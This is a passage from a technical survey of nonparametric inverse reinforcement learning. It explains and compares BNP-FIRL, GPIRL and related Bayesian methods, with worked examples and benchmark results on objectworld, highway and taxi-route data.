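- $U_{mk}$ is 1 if it appears as it is, and 0 if it appears negated.
- $x_m$ is 1 if atomic feature $m$ is in use at all. If it is 0, the feature drops out of every composite feature.

Composite feature $k$ is then

$$\phi_k = \bigwedge_{m:\;x_m=1,\;Z_{mk}=1}\tilde\psi_m^{(k)},\qquad \tilde\psi_m^{(k)} = \begin{cases}\psi_m & \text{if } U_{mk}=1,\\ \neg\psi_m & \text{if } U_{mk}=0.\end{cases}$$

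It equals 1 in states where every condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and the reward is $w^\top\phi$ as before.

The prior on $Z$ is the Indian buffet process, a probability distribution over binary matrices with an unlimited number of columns. It is named for a story about customers choosing from an endless row of dishes. In BNP-FIRL the customers are atomic features and the dishes are composite features. The first atomic feature belongs to a number of composite features drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\alpha$. (This $\alpha$ is not the weight of the entropy bonus.) Atomic feature $m$ belongs to each existing composite feature with probability $\zeta_k/m$, where $\zeta_k$ is the number of earlier atomic features in it, and also to a Poisson number of new ones with mean $\alpha/m$.

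In one draw with $\alpha = 1$, "fast" starts two composite features. "Police near" could join each of them with probability 1/2, but it joins only the second and starts no new ones. "Raining" could join the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, but it joins neither and starts a third.

| $Z$ | Composite 1 | Composite 2 | Composite 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1 | 0 |
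| Police near | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raining | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If nothing is negated, the composite features are "fast", "fast and police near" and "raining". With weights of 1, −3 and 0, they give exactly the driver's reward.

The formula behind the story starts with a fixed number of columns $K$:

$$P(Z\mid\alpha)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\frac{\alpha}{K}\,\Gamma\!\left(\zeta_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}\right)\Gamma(M-\zeta_k+1)}{\Gamma\!\left(M+1+\frac{\alpha}{K}\right)}.$$

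$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and $\zeta_k$ is now the total for column $k$. Each column has its own probability of including an atomic feature. That probability has a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha/K$ and 1, and averaging over it gives the formula. As $K$ grows, the typical probability shrinks and almost every column is empty. In the limit of infinitely many columns, the expected number of nonempty columns is $\alpha(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1M)$.

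With 31 atomic features and $\alpha=1$, this is about 4 composite features. But each atomic feature belongs to $\alpha$ of them on average, so there are nearly 8 conditions per composite feature whatever $\alpha$ is, and a conjunction of 8 conditions is rarely true. The prior on $x$ keeps the formulas short by using each atomic feature only with probability $\kappa$, which has a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. If $a=1$ and $b=4$, a fifth of the atomic features are used on average, and the composite features have about 1.5 conditions each. So $\alpha$ controls the number of composite features, while $a$ and $b$ control how many atomic features they use. Each entry of $U$ is 1 with probability 1/2.

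If $x$ switches off "raining" in the draw above, the third composite feature has no conditions left. An empty conjunction is true everywhere by convention, so the feature adds a constant to the reward. This is harmless unless the agent's choices affect when an episode ends.

### Sampling the formulas

The algorithm uses Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood. To score a set of arrays and weights, it builds the reward, solves the MDP for $Q^*$, and multiplies the Boltzmann-rational probabilities of the observed actions. Choi and Kim sample from the posterior, as in the original Bayesian IRL. One sweep goes as follows, where $L$ is the likelihood with everything else held fixed.

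1. For each atomic feature $m$, let $n$ be the number of other atomic features in use. Set $x_m$ to 1 or 0 at random, with odds of $L(x_m{=}1)\,(a+n)$ to $L(x_m{=}0)\,(b+M-1-n)$. (The published formula has $M$ in place of $M-1$, which counts feature $m$ itself as unused.)
2. For each entry of $U$, choose 1 or 0 with odds equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
3. For each entry $Z_{mk}$ whose column contains at least one other atomic feature, let $n_k$ be the number of others. Choose 1 or 0 with odds of $L(Z_{mk}{=}1)\,n_k$ to $L(Z_{mk}{=}0)\,(M-n_k)$.
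4. For each $m$, propose a Poisson number of new columns that contain only feature $m$, with mean $\alpha/M$. Draw their entries of $U$ and their weights from the priors. Accept the proposal with probability $\min(1, L_{\text{new}}/L_{\text{old}})$.
5. For each weight, propose a small Gaussian step to $w'_k$ and accept it with probability $\min\bigl(1,\,L(w'_k)P(w'_k)/L(w_k)P(w_k)\bigr)$.

For step 4, the paper's text gives the mean as $\alpha/m$, but its pseudocode has $\alpha/M$. The pseudocode is right because the order of the atomic features is arbitrary, so the sampler can treat each one as the last to arrive. The published acceptance ratio also appends the new columns to the old ones, so the list of columns could only grow. The usual fix is to replace the columns that contain only feature $m$ with the new ones.

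The driver example shows how the loop can find a missing combination. Suppose she makes ten choices without police, seven of them fast, and ten near police, one of them fast. All three atomic features are in use, and the current reward has only "fast", with a weight of −0.30. With $\alpha=1$, step 4 proposes at least one new column for "police near" on 28 per cent of sweeps. Suppose it proposes one with a weight of −3. On its own, this feature does not change her choice probabilities, so the sampler always accepts it.

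In the next sweep, step 3 can add "fast" to the new column. The prior odds of adding it are 1 to 2. If the entry in $U$ is 1, adding "fast" makes the data 8.9 times as likely, because the composite feature then explains why she slows down near police. That raises the probability of adding it to 82 per cent. Step 5 can then move the weight on "fast" alone from −0.30 towards 1.

Planning takes most of the time. With 31 atomic and 4 composite features, a sweep has up to 314 decisions, and each can require solving the MDP again. A program can skip that step for many decisions. For example, flipping an entry of $U$ has no effect if the corresponding entry of $Z$ is 0.

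The sampler returns many different formulas. Choi and Kim estimate the reward by averaging the rewards of all the samples, as Ramachandran and Amir do. They can't average the formulas, because one sample may have three composite features and another five. To show what the algorithm has learned, they pick the sample with the highest posterior probability, so the formulas they show are not quite the reward the agent uses. To transfer the mean reward to a new environment, a program has to evaluate every sample there and average the results.

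*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (Hahn and Zoubir, 2017) describes BNP-FIRL as feature selection rather than feature learning, because the modeller still supplies every atomic feature. The atomic features also have to be binary, so a continuous quantity such as distance needs a separate feature for each threshold. The sampler can place a boundary only at one of these thresholds.

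### GPIRL: similar features, similar rewards

Two years before BNP-FIRL, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, had replaced formulas with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, under which the rewards of any set of states are jointly Gaussian. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of two states. Their algorithm, GPIRL, uses

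$$k(i,j) = v\,\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac12\sum_m\lambda_m\,(\psi_{im}-\psi_{jm})^2\Bigr),$$

where $\psi_{im}$ is the value of feature $m$ in state $i$, $v$ is the overall variance, and $\lambda_m$ is the relevance weight of feature $m$. The features can be binary or continuous.

A high relevance weight on a feature lets the reward change with that feature. If "police near" has a weight of 4, two fast states that differ only in whether police are near have a correlation of 0.14, so their rewards can be very different. If "raining" has a weight of 0.01, two states that differ only in the weather have a correlation of 0.995 and nearly the same reward. The kernel doesn't require the effects of speed and police to be additive, so GPIRL can represent the driver's reward without a separate feature for their combination.

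GPIRL learns the rewards $u$ at a set of inducing points, which are chosen positions in feature space, and interpolates between them. The reward in all states is

$$r = K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u,$$

where $K_{uu}$ holds the covariances among the inducing points and $K_{ru}$ those between all the states and the inducing points. The exact calculation would average over every reward the Gaussian process allows between the points, but this has no closed form. Levine and colleagues therefore use the mean, as if the interpolation were exact. The algorithm looks for the $u$, $v$ and $\lambda$ that maximise

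$$\log P(D\mid r)\;-\;\tfrac12u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}u\;-\;\tfrac12\log|K_{uu}|\;+\;\log P(v,\lambda).$$

The first term is the log-probability of the observed actions. The demonstrator model averages the soft values of the next states, so in random environments it is the corrected, causal version of maximum entropy with an entropy weight of 1, though Levine and colleagues just call it maximum entropy. The second term penalises rewards that differ more than expected under the kernel, and the third penalises kernels that allow too much variety.

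Together, the middle two terms can identify which features matter. Suppose $v=4$ and two inducing points differ in one feature. If both points have a reward of 1, a relevance weight of 0.01 for that feature scores 2.4 higher than a weight of 4, which makes it 11 times as probable. If the rewards are 1 and −2, the weight of 0.01 scores 110 lower than the weight of 4.

A program first chooses the inducing points and starting values. In each iteration, it then builds the kernel matrices, computes the reward in every state, solves for the soft values, and evaluates the objective and its derivatives. The derivative of the objective's first term with respect to a state's reward is roughly how much more often the demonstrator visits that state than the current policy does. The chain rule converts this into derivatives with respect to $u$, $v$ and $\lambda$, and L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, uses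 the derivatives to update these parameters.

Inverting $K_{uu}$ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. On a 32 by 32 grid, using 100 points instead of all 1,024 states makes the inversion about a thousand times faster. Levine and colleagues use every state in the demonstrations as an inducing point, then add random states until they reach the desired number. A reward with two constant regions could in principle be captured with only two well-placed points, but the modeller doesn't know in advance where to put them. Using fewer points doesn't speed up the planning, which still covers every state at every step.

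### Keeping the kernel from collapsing

The third term of the objective, $-\tfrac12\log|K_{uu}|$, grows without limit if $v$ or all the relevance weights shrink to zero, and the other terms stay finite as long as $u$ also shrinks to zero. Without a safeguard, the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour, would score highest.

Levine and colleagues use two safeguards. They treat the position of each inducing point as slightly uncertain, which multiplies the covariance between different points by $\exp(-\sigma^2\sum_m\lambda_m)$, with $\sigma^2$ fixed at 0.005. Two different points then never correlate perfectly, provided that at least one feature matters. They also choose the prior

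$$\log P(v,\lambda) = -\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\bigl(K_{uu}^{-2}\bigr) - \sum_m\log(\lambda_m+1).$$

The trace term becomes very negative when the reward at one inducing point almost determines the reward at another, or when $v$ is tiny. The last term favors small relevance weights, so the kernel relies on few features.

The trace term can also make it hard to ignore a feature. Suppose the relevance weights are 4 for speed, 4 for police and 0.01 for rain, and two inducing points differ only in the weather. The uncertain positions lower the correlation between these points from 0.995 to 0.956. The trace term then adds a penalty of 16 when $v=4$, far more than the other terms improve by ignoring the rain, but only 0.4 when $v=25$. So a poorly chosen starting value for $v$ may lead the optimiser towards the wrong features.

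### Rewards that change abruptly

The kernel above suits rewards that change smoothly. The driver's dislike of speeding may instead begin sharply when a police car is two lengths away, and stay the same at every greater or smaller distance. A high relevance weight for distance would allow the jump, but would also let the reward vary between 10 lengths and 12. For such cases, Levine and colleagues pass each feature through an S-shaped curve before computing the kernel:

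$$g_m(\psi) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(\psi-c_m)/\ell_m\bigr)}.$$

The reward changes most around the centre $c_m$, and $\ell_m$ sets how gradual the change is. With a centre of 2 and $\ell_m=0.2$, distances of 1.5 and 2.5 become 0.08 and 0.92, while 10 and 12 both become almost exactly 1. The algorithm learns the centres and scales along with its other parameters. Transforming the features this way is more flexible than fitting an S-curve to the reward itself, since the reward can still rise and fall around each centre. The noise in the inducing points' positions needs a matching correction, which adds one more learned parameter per feature.

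The warped kernel makes the optimisation harder. If the true threshold is 5 lengths but the current centre is 2 with $\ell_m=0.2$, a small move of the centre changes the warped value at 5 lengths at a rate of only about 1.5 millionths per unit. The optimiser then has almost no gradient to correct the centre, and it stops at a local optimum. The objective has local optima even without warping, because the algorithm learns the kernel and the rewards together. Levine and colleagues restart the search from a few random starting values and keep the best result, which makes a good solution more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

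Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, avoid local optima when the observer sees an optimal demonstrator's action in every state and the modeller fixes the Gaussian prior in advance, because finding the most probable reward is then a convex problem. For noisy or incomplete observations, they use a separate Gaussian process for each action and treat the data as preferences between actions. An action is more likely to be preferred if its Q-value is higher.

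For a new environment, GPIRL computes the covariances between the new states and the old inducing points and interpolates as before. Far from every inducing point, the covariances are close to zero, and so is the predicted reward. If all the learned rewards are negative, GPIRL therefore predicts a higher reward for an unfamiliar state than for any familiar one. Levine and colleagues suggest using the Gaussian process's variance to avoid such states or to ask for more demonstrations, but GPIRL uses only the mean. The variance would show how far a state is from the inducing points, but not how many other values of $u$ fit the demonstrations equally well, because the algorithm keeps only one.

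### A second layer

GPIRL performs poorly when states with similar features have very different rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* gives an example in which each square of a grid is red or blue, and the reward depends on the 3 by 3 block around the agent. The reward is 1 if the block has four blue squares, −1 if it has five, and 0 otherwise. Changing one square can turn the best reward into the worst, while two blocks with four blue squares each may differ in eight of the nine positions. No set of relevance weights makes blocks with the same count similar and blocks with different counts dissimilar. BNP-FIRL could represent this reward, but doing so directly requires a separate composite feature for each of the 126 arrangements of four blue squares and each of the 126 arrangements of five.

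The deep version uses two layers of Gaussian processes, the first to turn the original features into hidden ones and the second to turn the hidden features into rewards. States with the same count can then be close together in the hidden space even if their original features differ. Because the hidden features are uncertain, GPIRL's approximation no longer suffices, and the algorithm maximises a lower bound on the probability of the demonstrations. With $n$ states and $K$ inducing points per layer, the Gaussian process calculations take time proportional to $nK^2$ instead of $n^3$. The hidden features have no names, so the result is harder to inspect than a list of relevance weights.

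### Several rewards instead of several features

Other IRL methods use nonparametric priors to infer the number of reward functions. In 2012, Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* addressed demonstrations from several people with different rewards. If cautious and reckless drivers contribute to the same dataset, a single reward describes neither group. Choi and Kim sort the trajectories into clusters with one reward each, using a Dirichlet process prior so that the number of clusters can grow with the data.

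The sampler removes one trajectory at a time and proposes a new place for it. The chance of joining a cluster is proportional to the number of trajectories already there, and the chance of starting a new cluster is proportional to a constant $\alpha$. With six trajectories in one cluster, three in another and $\alpha=1$, the tenth joins the first with probability 0.6, joins the second with probability 0.3 and starts its own with probability 0.1. A new cluster draws its reward from the prior. The sampler accepts the move with probability $\min(1, L_{\text{new}}/L_{\text{old}})$, where $L$ is the likelihood of that trajectory under the cluster's reward. It then updates each cluster's reward with a random step that leans uphill:

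$$r' = r + \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla\log f(r) + \tau\varepsilon.$$

Here $f$ is the prior times the likelihood of the cluster's trajectories, $\tau$ is the step size, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. A second acceptance test corrects for the bias in the proposed steps.

Each cluster's reward is still linear in the features the modeller supplies. The method can separate cautious drivers from reckless ones, but it can't combine "fast" and "police near" into a single feature. It also assumes the reward stays the same throughout a trajectory.

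Michini and How dropped that last assumption in 2012 by applying a prior of the same kind to the steps within a demonstration. Suppose the cyclist goes to a bakery and then rides home. A reward for being at the bakery doesn't explain why she leaves, and a reward for being at home doesn't explain the detour. Their method splits the ride into parts, inferring the number of subgoals from the data, and gives each part a subgoal, which is a single place with a positive reward. This replaces one complicated reward with several simple ones, though an apprentice also needs a rule for when to move to the next subgoal.

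### Scaling up since 2025

Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, list the persistent difficulties of learning with Gaussian processes: kernels are hard to choose, large datasets take a lot of computation, and problems with many dimensions need too much data. They expect neural networks to ease the last two. IRL also requires solving an MDP for every candidate reward.

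Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated planning by learning a distribution over optimal Q-values instead of rewards. Going from a reward to its Q-values requires planning, but the reverse takes one step:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

For the cyclist at the fork, the track has a Q-value of 7.8. The 20 per cent chance of having to climb out of the ditch contributes $0.9\times0.2\times10=1.8$ of this. The remaining 6 is the expected reward for taking the track, $0.8\times10-0.2\times10$.

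A neural network gives each state-action pair a mean Q-value, a standard deviation and a position in a learned space. A kernel like GPIRL's uses these positions to determine how the Q-values correlate. Training makes the observed actions likely under a Boltzmann-rational model and penalises the distance between the resulting distribution over rewards and the prior. The maximum of several Gaussian Q-values isn't Gaussian, so the method approximates the maximum by combining the Q-values in pairs.

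On 100 random grids, the method's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier variational method. As far as its developers know, it is also the first Bayesian IRL method to work from raw pixels. On the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, its policies scored nearly as well as those of a strong imitation method. Bajgar and colleagues did not compare the recovered rewards with the true ones in those games, so the accuracy of the intervals on large problems is unknown. The method trains its distribution only on states in the data, and they recommend adding states from outside the demonstrations.

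The clustering approach has proved harder to speed up. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, divided the trajectories among several processors. Eight processors were 4.8 times as fast as one, but agreement between recovered and true clusters fell from 0.80 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After each sweep, the program treated clusters from two processors as the same only if their weights agreed to within a millionth, but the processors' independent random steps soon made the weights differ by more than that. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose updating the weights in one central process instead.

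Their single-processor test also shows that perfect clusters don't guarantee accurate rewards. A longer run correctly sorted all 20 demonstrations by which of two types of agent produced them. But with every weight vector scaled to length 1, the true weights were on average 1.36 away from the nearest recovered ones, almost as far as two vectors at right angles, which are 1.41 apart. A single reward fitted to all the demonstrations was slightly closer, at 1.19. Some of this distance may come from differences that don't affect behaviour.

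Researchers have also continued to work on explicit features. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) automatically selects relevant state features for continuous control and uses them to build a compact reward that people can read and amend.

### Assumptions, results and costs

| Method | Assumes | Returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRL | Optimal demonstrator, binary atomic features | One reward, with one composite feature true per state | Repeated optimisation over all states |
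| BNP-FIRL | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, binary atomic features, a reward made of few conjunctions | Many samples of readable formulas and weights | Planning for almost every proposed change |
| GPIRL | Maximum causal entropy demonstrator, a kernel that suits the reward | One reward function and a relevance weight per feature | Planning and a matrix inversion at every step, with restarts |
| Deep Gaussian process | As GPIRL, but similar features need not mean similar rewards | One reward function of hidden features | As GPIRL, with more to learn |
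| Dirichlet process mixture | Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, one linear reward per trajectory | Clusters of trajectories with a reward each | Planning for each cluster in every sweep |
| Subgoal partitioning | Each part of a demonstration heads for one place | A list of subgoals and the steps that belong to each | Planning for every candidate subgoal |
| Q-based variational IRL | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, roughly Gaussian uncertainty | An approximate distribution over Q-values and rewards | Training a neural network, with data from beyond the demonstrations |

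## Comparing the two methods on the same problems

Choi and Kim compared BNP-FIRL, which builds a reward from logical combinations of features, with GPIRL, which assumes that similar features mean similar rewards. They used two simulations on which Levine and colleagues had tested GPIRL two years earlier, and also ran FIRL, the older method based on regression trees. They scored every recovered reward by its expected value difference (EVD). The true reward in each simulation is a short logical formula, the kind BNP-FIRL is designed to find.

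### Objectworld

Objectworld is a grid, here 32 by 32 squares, with coloured objects in random places. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, but with probability 0.3 it slips and moves in a random direction. A square's reward is 1 if it is less than 3 squares from an object of colour 1 and less than 2 from an object of colour 2. The reward is −2 if only the first condition holds, and 0 otherwise. Any other colours don't affect the reward. The atomic features are statements such as "colour 1 is less than 5 squares away", with 32 distances for each colour. With four colours there are 128 features, and the true reward uses two.

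Choi and Kim generated 10 training grids and, for each one, 10 transfer grids with the objects in new places. When the 20-step demonstrations came from an optimal policy, BNP-FIRL and GPIRL did about equally well, and both beat FIRL. When the demonstrator acted at random on 20 per cent of steps, BNP-FIRL had a lower EVD than either of the others.

BNP-FIRL also returns a reward that a person can check. Choi and Kim show one with four composite features:

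| Weight | Composite feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Colour 1 within 3 and colour 2 within 2 |
| −11.53 | Colour 1 within 3 and colour 2 not within 2 |
| −7.29 | Colour 1 within 3, colour 2 not within 2, and colour 3 within 9 |
| 0.51 | Colour 3 not within 9 |

Colour 3 is a distractor, so the last two lines are mistakes, though mostly harmless. Where colour 3 is within 9 squares, the weights add up to 8.6 near both relevant colours, −18.8 near colour 1 alone and 0 elsewhere. This is roughly nine times the true reward, and the scale doesn't affect the optimal policy. Farther from colour 3, the penalty is only −11.0, which is too small relative to the bonus of 9.1. With a dozen objects of colour 3 on the grid, most squares would lie within 9 of one, so the demonstrations would contain little evidence against the mistake. FIRL produced 21 features because only one of its composite features can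 be true in any state.

Levine and colleagues had repeated their own objectworld tests eight times, with four transfer grids each time. Their demonstrator made mistakes, but it made them according to the demonstrator model built into GPIRL. With 16 or more demonstrations of 8 steps each, the policies from GPIRL's rewards did as well as those from the true reward. With 32 demonstrations, they continued to do so as the number of colours rose to 12. FIRL and a linear maximum entropy method did consistently worse.

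### The highway, and why transfer tests matter

In the second simulation, a car on a three-lane highway can change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of the traffic. In Choi and Kim's version, attempts to change lanes or speed fail 30 per cent of the time. The demonstrator drives as fast as possible but avoids the two highest speeds within a distance of 2 of a police vehicle. The algorithms learned from 200 steps of an optimal policy, and Choi and Kim averaged the results over 10 highways.

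GPIRL did slightly better than BNP-FIRL here. In Choi and Kim's maps of the recovered rewards, both methods came very close to the true reward, while FIRL's was very different. The demonstrations contained no random actions, so the result fits the objectworld pattern, in which BNP-FIRL led only when the demonstrator was noisy.

Levine and colleagues' highway tests show that a good result on the training environment can be misleading. With binary features, GPIRL was only modestly better than FIRL and the linear methods on the highways that produced the demonstrations. On four new random highways, the older methods did much worse than GPIRL. Levine and colleagues conclude that these methods had learned a reasonable reward for the training highway but expressed it in the wrong features. Suppose most of the police on the training highway are in the right-hand lane. A penalty for using that lane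 would produce nearly correct driving there, but not on a highway where the police are in other lanes.

People also tried to drive by the same rule. GPIRL did about as well with their recorded demonstrations as with simulated ones, and better than the other methods. This suggests that its demonstrator model describes human mistakes reasonably well, at least in a simple driving game.

Levine and colleagues chose both tasks to be hard for linear methods. They expect a linear maximum entropy method to do about as well as GPIRL when the reward is linear in the features the modeller already has.

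### Taxi drivers in San Francisco

Choi and Kim's third test used 500 real trips by 10 taxis on a network of 20,531 road segments. The atomic features were the type of road, its speed limit, the number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of each turn. Each algorithm fitted a reward to four fifths of the trips and predicted the routes of the remaining fifth.

| Method | Turns predicted correctly | Share of distance on the right roads |
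|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Weights set by counting how often drivers used each feature | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| MAP Bayesian IRL (the single most probable reward) | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| BNP-FIRL | 86.3% | 48.7% |

BNP-FIRL performed best, but its composite features account for little of the improvement. MAP Bayesian IRL, which uses the same likelihood with only the atomic features, was 1.3 percentage points behind on turns. It was 4.7 points ahead of maximum entropy IRL, which used the same atomic features and did worse than simple counting.

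GPIRL is missing from the table because every trip has its own destination, and so its own MDP, and Choi and Kim found no straightforward way to make GPIRL or FIRL learn one reward from many MDPs. The only test on real data therefore does not show which of the two methods is better.

It also can't show whether BNP-FIRL's reward was right, because nobody knows the drivers' true reward. The largest penalty was for hard left turns, which is plausible. The reward also penalises highways and roads with speed limits above 40 miles per hour, which Choi and Kim attribute to the short trips, averaging 2.27 miles. If they are right, the drivers don't dislike highways as such, and the same weights could mispredict the route of a longer trip, such as a ride to the airport.

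### Later comparisons

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Choi and Oh also ran both methods on objectworld, with the same grid size, slip probability and true reward as Choi and Kim, but got a very different result. The table gives the average EVD over eight runs.

| Method | 10 demonstrations | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraged Gaussian process, 30% bad examples | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
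| GPIRL | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| BNP-FIRL | 10.76 | 9.99 | 10.19 | 10.27 |
| Linear maximum entropy | 18.33 | 15.68 | 13.79 | 13.70 |

Lee and colleagues don't explain why BNP-FIRL did so badly on a task where it had tied with GPIRL. The number of features isn't the reason, because their more detailed description of two colours gave 128 binary features, as many as Choi and Kim had with four colours. A shortage of data isn't the reason either, because 64 times as many demonstrations made almost no difference. A sampler that stopped too early, or badly chosen settings for the prior or the likelihood, could explain why the results stayed flat, but this is a guess. Until someone repeats the test, the tie in Choi and Kim's paper is weaker evidence than it looked.

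The leveraged method in the first row extends GPIRL to learn from examples of what not to do. Each demonstrator has a proficiency $l$ between −1 and 1, and the method multiplies GPIRL's kernel by

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\,|l_i-l_j|\right).$$

The factor is 1 for two experts and −1 for an expert and a demonstrator who does everything wrong, so states that the bad demonstrator seeks out get a low reward. Good demonstrators rarely go near bad states, so the bad examples provide information about those states that the good ones lack. They did not always help, however. When half of the examples were bad, the leveraged method did worse than GPIRL with both 10 demonstrations (0.79 against 0.66) and 80 (0.43 against 0.29). The simulated bad demonstrator also pursued the exact negative of the true reward, which would be hard to get people to do.

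The results in Budhraja and Oates's *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mostly favour BNP-FIRL. The experiments used 16 by 16 grids with a separate random reward for each square and features that encoded only the square's row and column. The score was the share of states where the recovered reward led to a different action from the demonstrator's. Unlike EVD, it counts harmless and disastrous mistakes equally. BNP-FIRL did better when 30 per cent of moves were random. When every move succeeded, GPIRL did better in ordinary MDPs, and BNP-FIRL did better in a variant where the agent is penalised for departing from its default behaviour. GPIRL was the fastest method in all four settings.

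When the grid had four goals in its corners, using a neural network to combine BNP-FIRL's sampled rewards, instead of averaging them, reduced the share of wrong actions from 31 to 27 per cent. Averaging did better with a single goal on a small grid.

Both methods have trouble when the reward depends on a count. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) introduced the grid of red and blue squares from the last section. BNP-FIRL did comparatively poorly on it because it would need hundreds of conjunctions. GPIRL needed many demonstrations, and its recovered reward was too smooth. A neural network did best on this grid, but on objectworld it matched GPIRL only when given more demonstrations.

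*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* reports that its two-layer method beat GPIRL on objectworld, the highway and the red and blue grid. On the red and blue grid, both methods did well in training and differed mainly on new grids. That comparison did not include BNP-FIRL.

Other tests of GPIRL had mixed results. On random grids, *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that GPIRL lost the least value at every grid size and number of demonstrations, and that a simpler kernel method was typically about 5 per cent behind. But *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that with 8 or fewer demonstrations on objectworld, GPIRL did no better than a linear method, while a weighted variant of GPIRL did substantially better than both.

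Researchers still use objectworld to test other methods. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) model a reward that falls as a state's features get farther from a learned point, with distance measured in a curved space. Over 16 repeats with four transfer grids, the most strongly curved version had a lower EVD than a linear method and a neural network. Rusu and colleagues did not test GPIRL or BNP-FIRL, so it is unknown how their method compares with either.

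### Why noise might change the ranking

Choi and Kim suggest that BNP-FIRL did better with a noisy demonstrator because its likelihood, the Boltzmann-rational one, is particularly robust to noise. Skalse and Abate's theorem, published ten years later, seems to support this. According to the theorem, a Boltzmann-rational model still recovers the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes each action at least some of the time and the best actions most often.

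Choi and Kim's noisy demonstrator fits this description. It has five actions and chooses at random 20 per cent of the time. If a random choice can also land on the best action, the demonstrator takes that action 84 per cent of the time and each of the others 4 per cent. EVD depends only on the optimal policy for the recovered reward, so by the theorem, BNP-FIRL should have a low EVD, given enough data. GPIRL uses the maximum causal entropy model, which has no such general guarantee.

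This explanation is an inference that no experiment has tested, and it is weakened by the fact that GPIRL's model also tolerates this kind of noise. Under a maximum causal entropy model, every reward that reproduces the behaviour has the same optimal policies as the centroid described earlier, which scores each action by the logarithm of its probability. If each state has a single best action, that action always scores $\log 0.84=-0.17$ and the others score $\log 0.04=-3.2$, so an agent that maximises this reward takes the best action in every state.

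The two models do differ when actions tie. If two actions are equally good and the demonstrator divides its choices between them, each has a probability of 44 per cent and scores −0.82. States with ties then score lower than states without them, although the demonstrator doesn't mind them. An agent with this reward might make a bad move to avoid a long run of such states. The Boltzmann-rational model doesn't have this problem. Ties are common on grids, where two routes are often equally short, so they may explain part of BNP-FIRL's advantage.

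However, neither calculation applies exactly to objectworld, because both assume unlimited data and a reward flexible enough to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. In objectworld the recovered reward can depend only on the state, and in general no such reward makes the best action exactly 84 per cent likely in every state.

The prior may matter as much as the likelihood. BNP-FIRL's prior favors a few short formulas, and the true reward consists of two. An accurate prior helps most when the data are noisy. BNP-FIRL also averages over many sampled rewards, while GPIRL returns only one. Separating these explanations would require running BNP-FIRL with GPIRL's likelihood, or GPIRL with BNP-FIRL's.

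Noise alone doesn't make GPIRL fail. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' demonstrations, 30 per cent of the actions were random, a larger share than in Choi and Kim's, yet GPIRL learned a good reward for objectworld from a small number of demonstrations.

### What the tests leave out

In the objectworld and highway tests, the algorithms were given the true dynamics, including the slip probability. The transfer environments had the objects or vehicles in different places but kept the same dynamics. A good transfer result therefore shows that a method found the right features, but not that the reward would still work if the slip probability were estimated wrongly or changed.

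The algorithms also had every feature they needed. Choi and Kim's list for objectworld includes both distances that define the true reward, so BNP-FIRL could represent that reward exactly. A modeller on a real problem would have to guess the thresholds and might leave out a colour. None of the direct comparisons between the two methods tested them with inaccurate or missing features.

Most of the averages cover only 8 or 10 random environments, and a random environment can lack what the test is meant to measure. Katupilla and Lakshminath checked 20 random versions of a 10 by 10 objectworld with five objects, and only one contained all three colours their demonstrators cared about. Their default grid had no blue objects, so a demonstrator meant to seek blue and avoid red could only avoid red. Larger grids with more objects are less likely to have this problem, but a small difference, such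 as GPIRL's lead on the highway, could still depend on the layouts.

Finally, a reward with a low EVD may still rank the worse policies incorrectly, and the spurious role of colour 3 might cause such errors. EPIC and STARC did not exist when Choi and Kim ran their tests, but anyone repeating the tests could now compute both.

### Which method to use

GPIRL is the safer default for a reward that isn't linear in its features. It accepts continuous features, it was faster in the one study that timed both methods, and several groups have obtained good results with it. It needs a few restarts to avoid poor local optima. Its advantage over a linear method may disappear with fewer than about ten demonstrations.

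BNP-FIRL is the better choice when people have to read and check the reward, provided the atomic features are binary and a few short formulas could plausibly describe what the demonstrator wants. It also has an advantage when the demonstrator's mistakes depend little on what is at stake, as with lapses of attention, and when each demonstration has its own goal, as with the taxi trips. Given Lee and colleagues' result, nobody should rely on an implementation of BNP-FIRL before testing it on a simulation with a known reward. If the EVD stays high as the number of demonstrations grows, the problem is probably the sampler or its settings.

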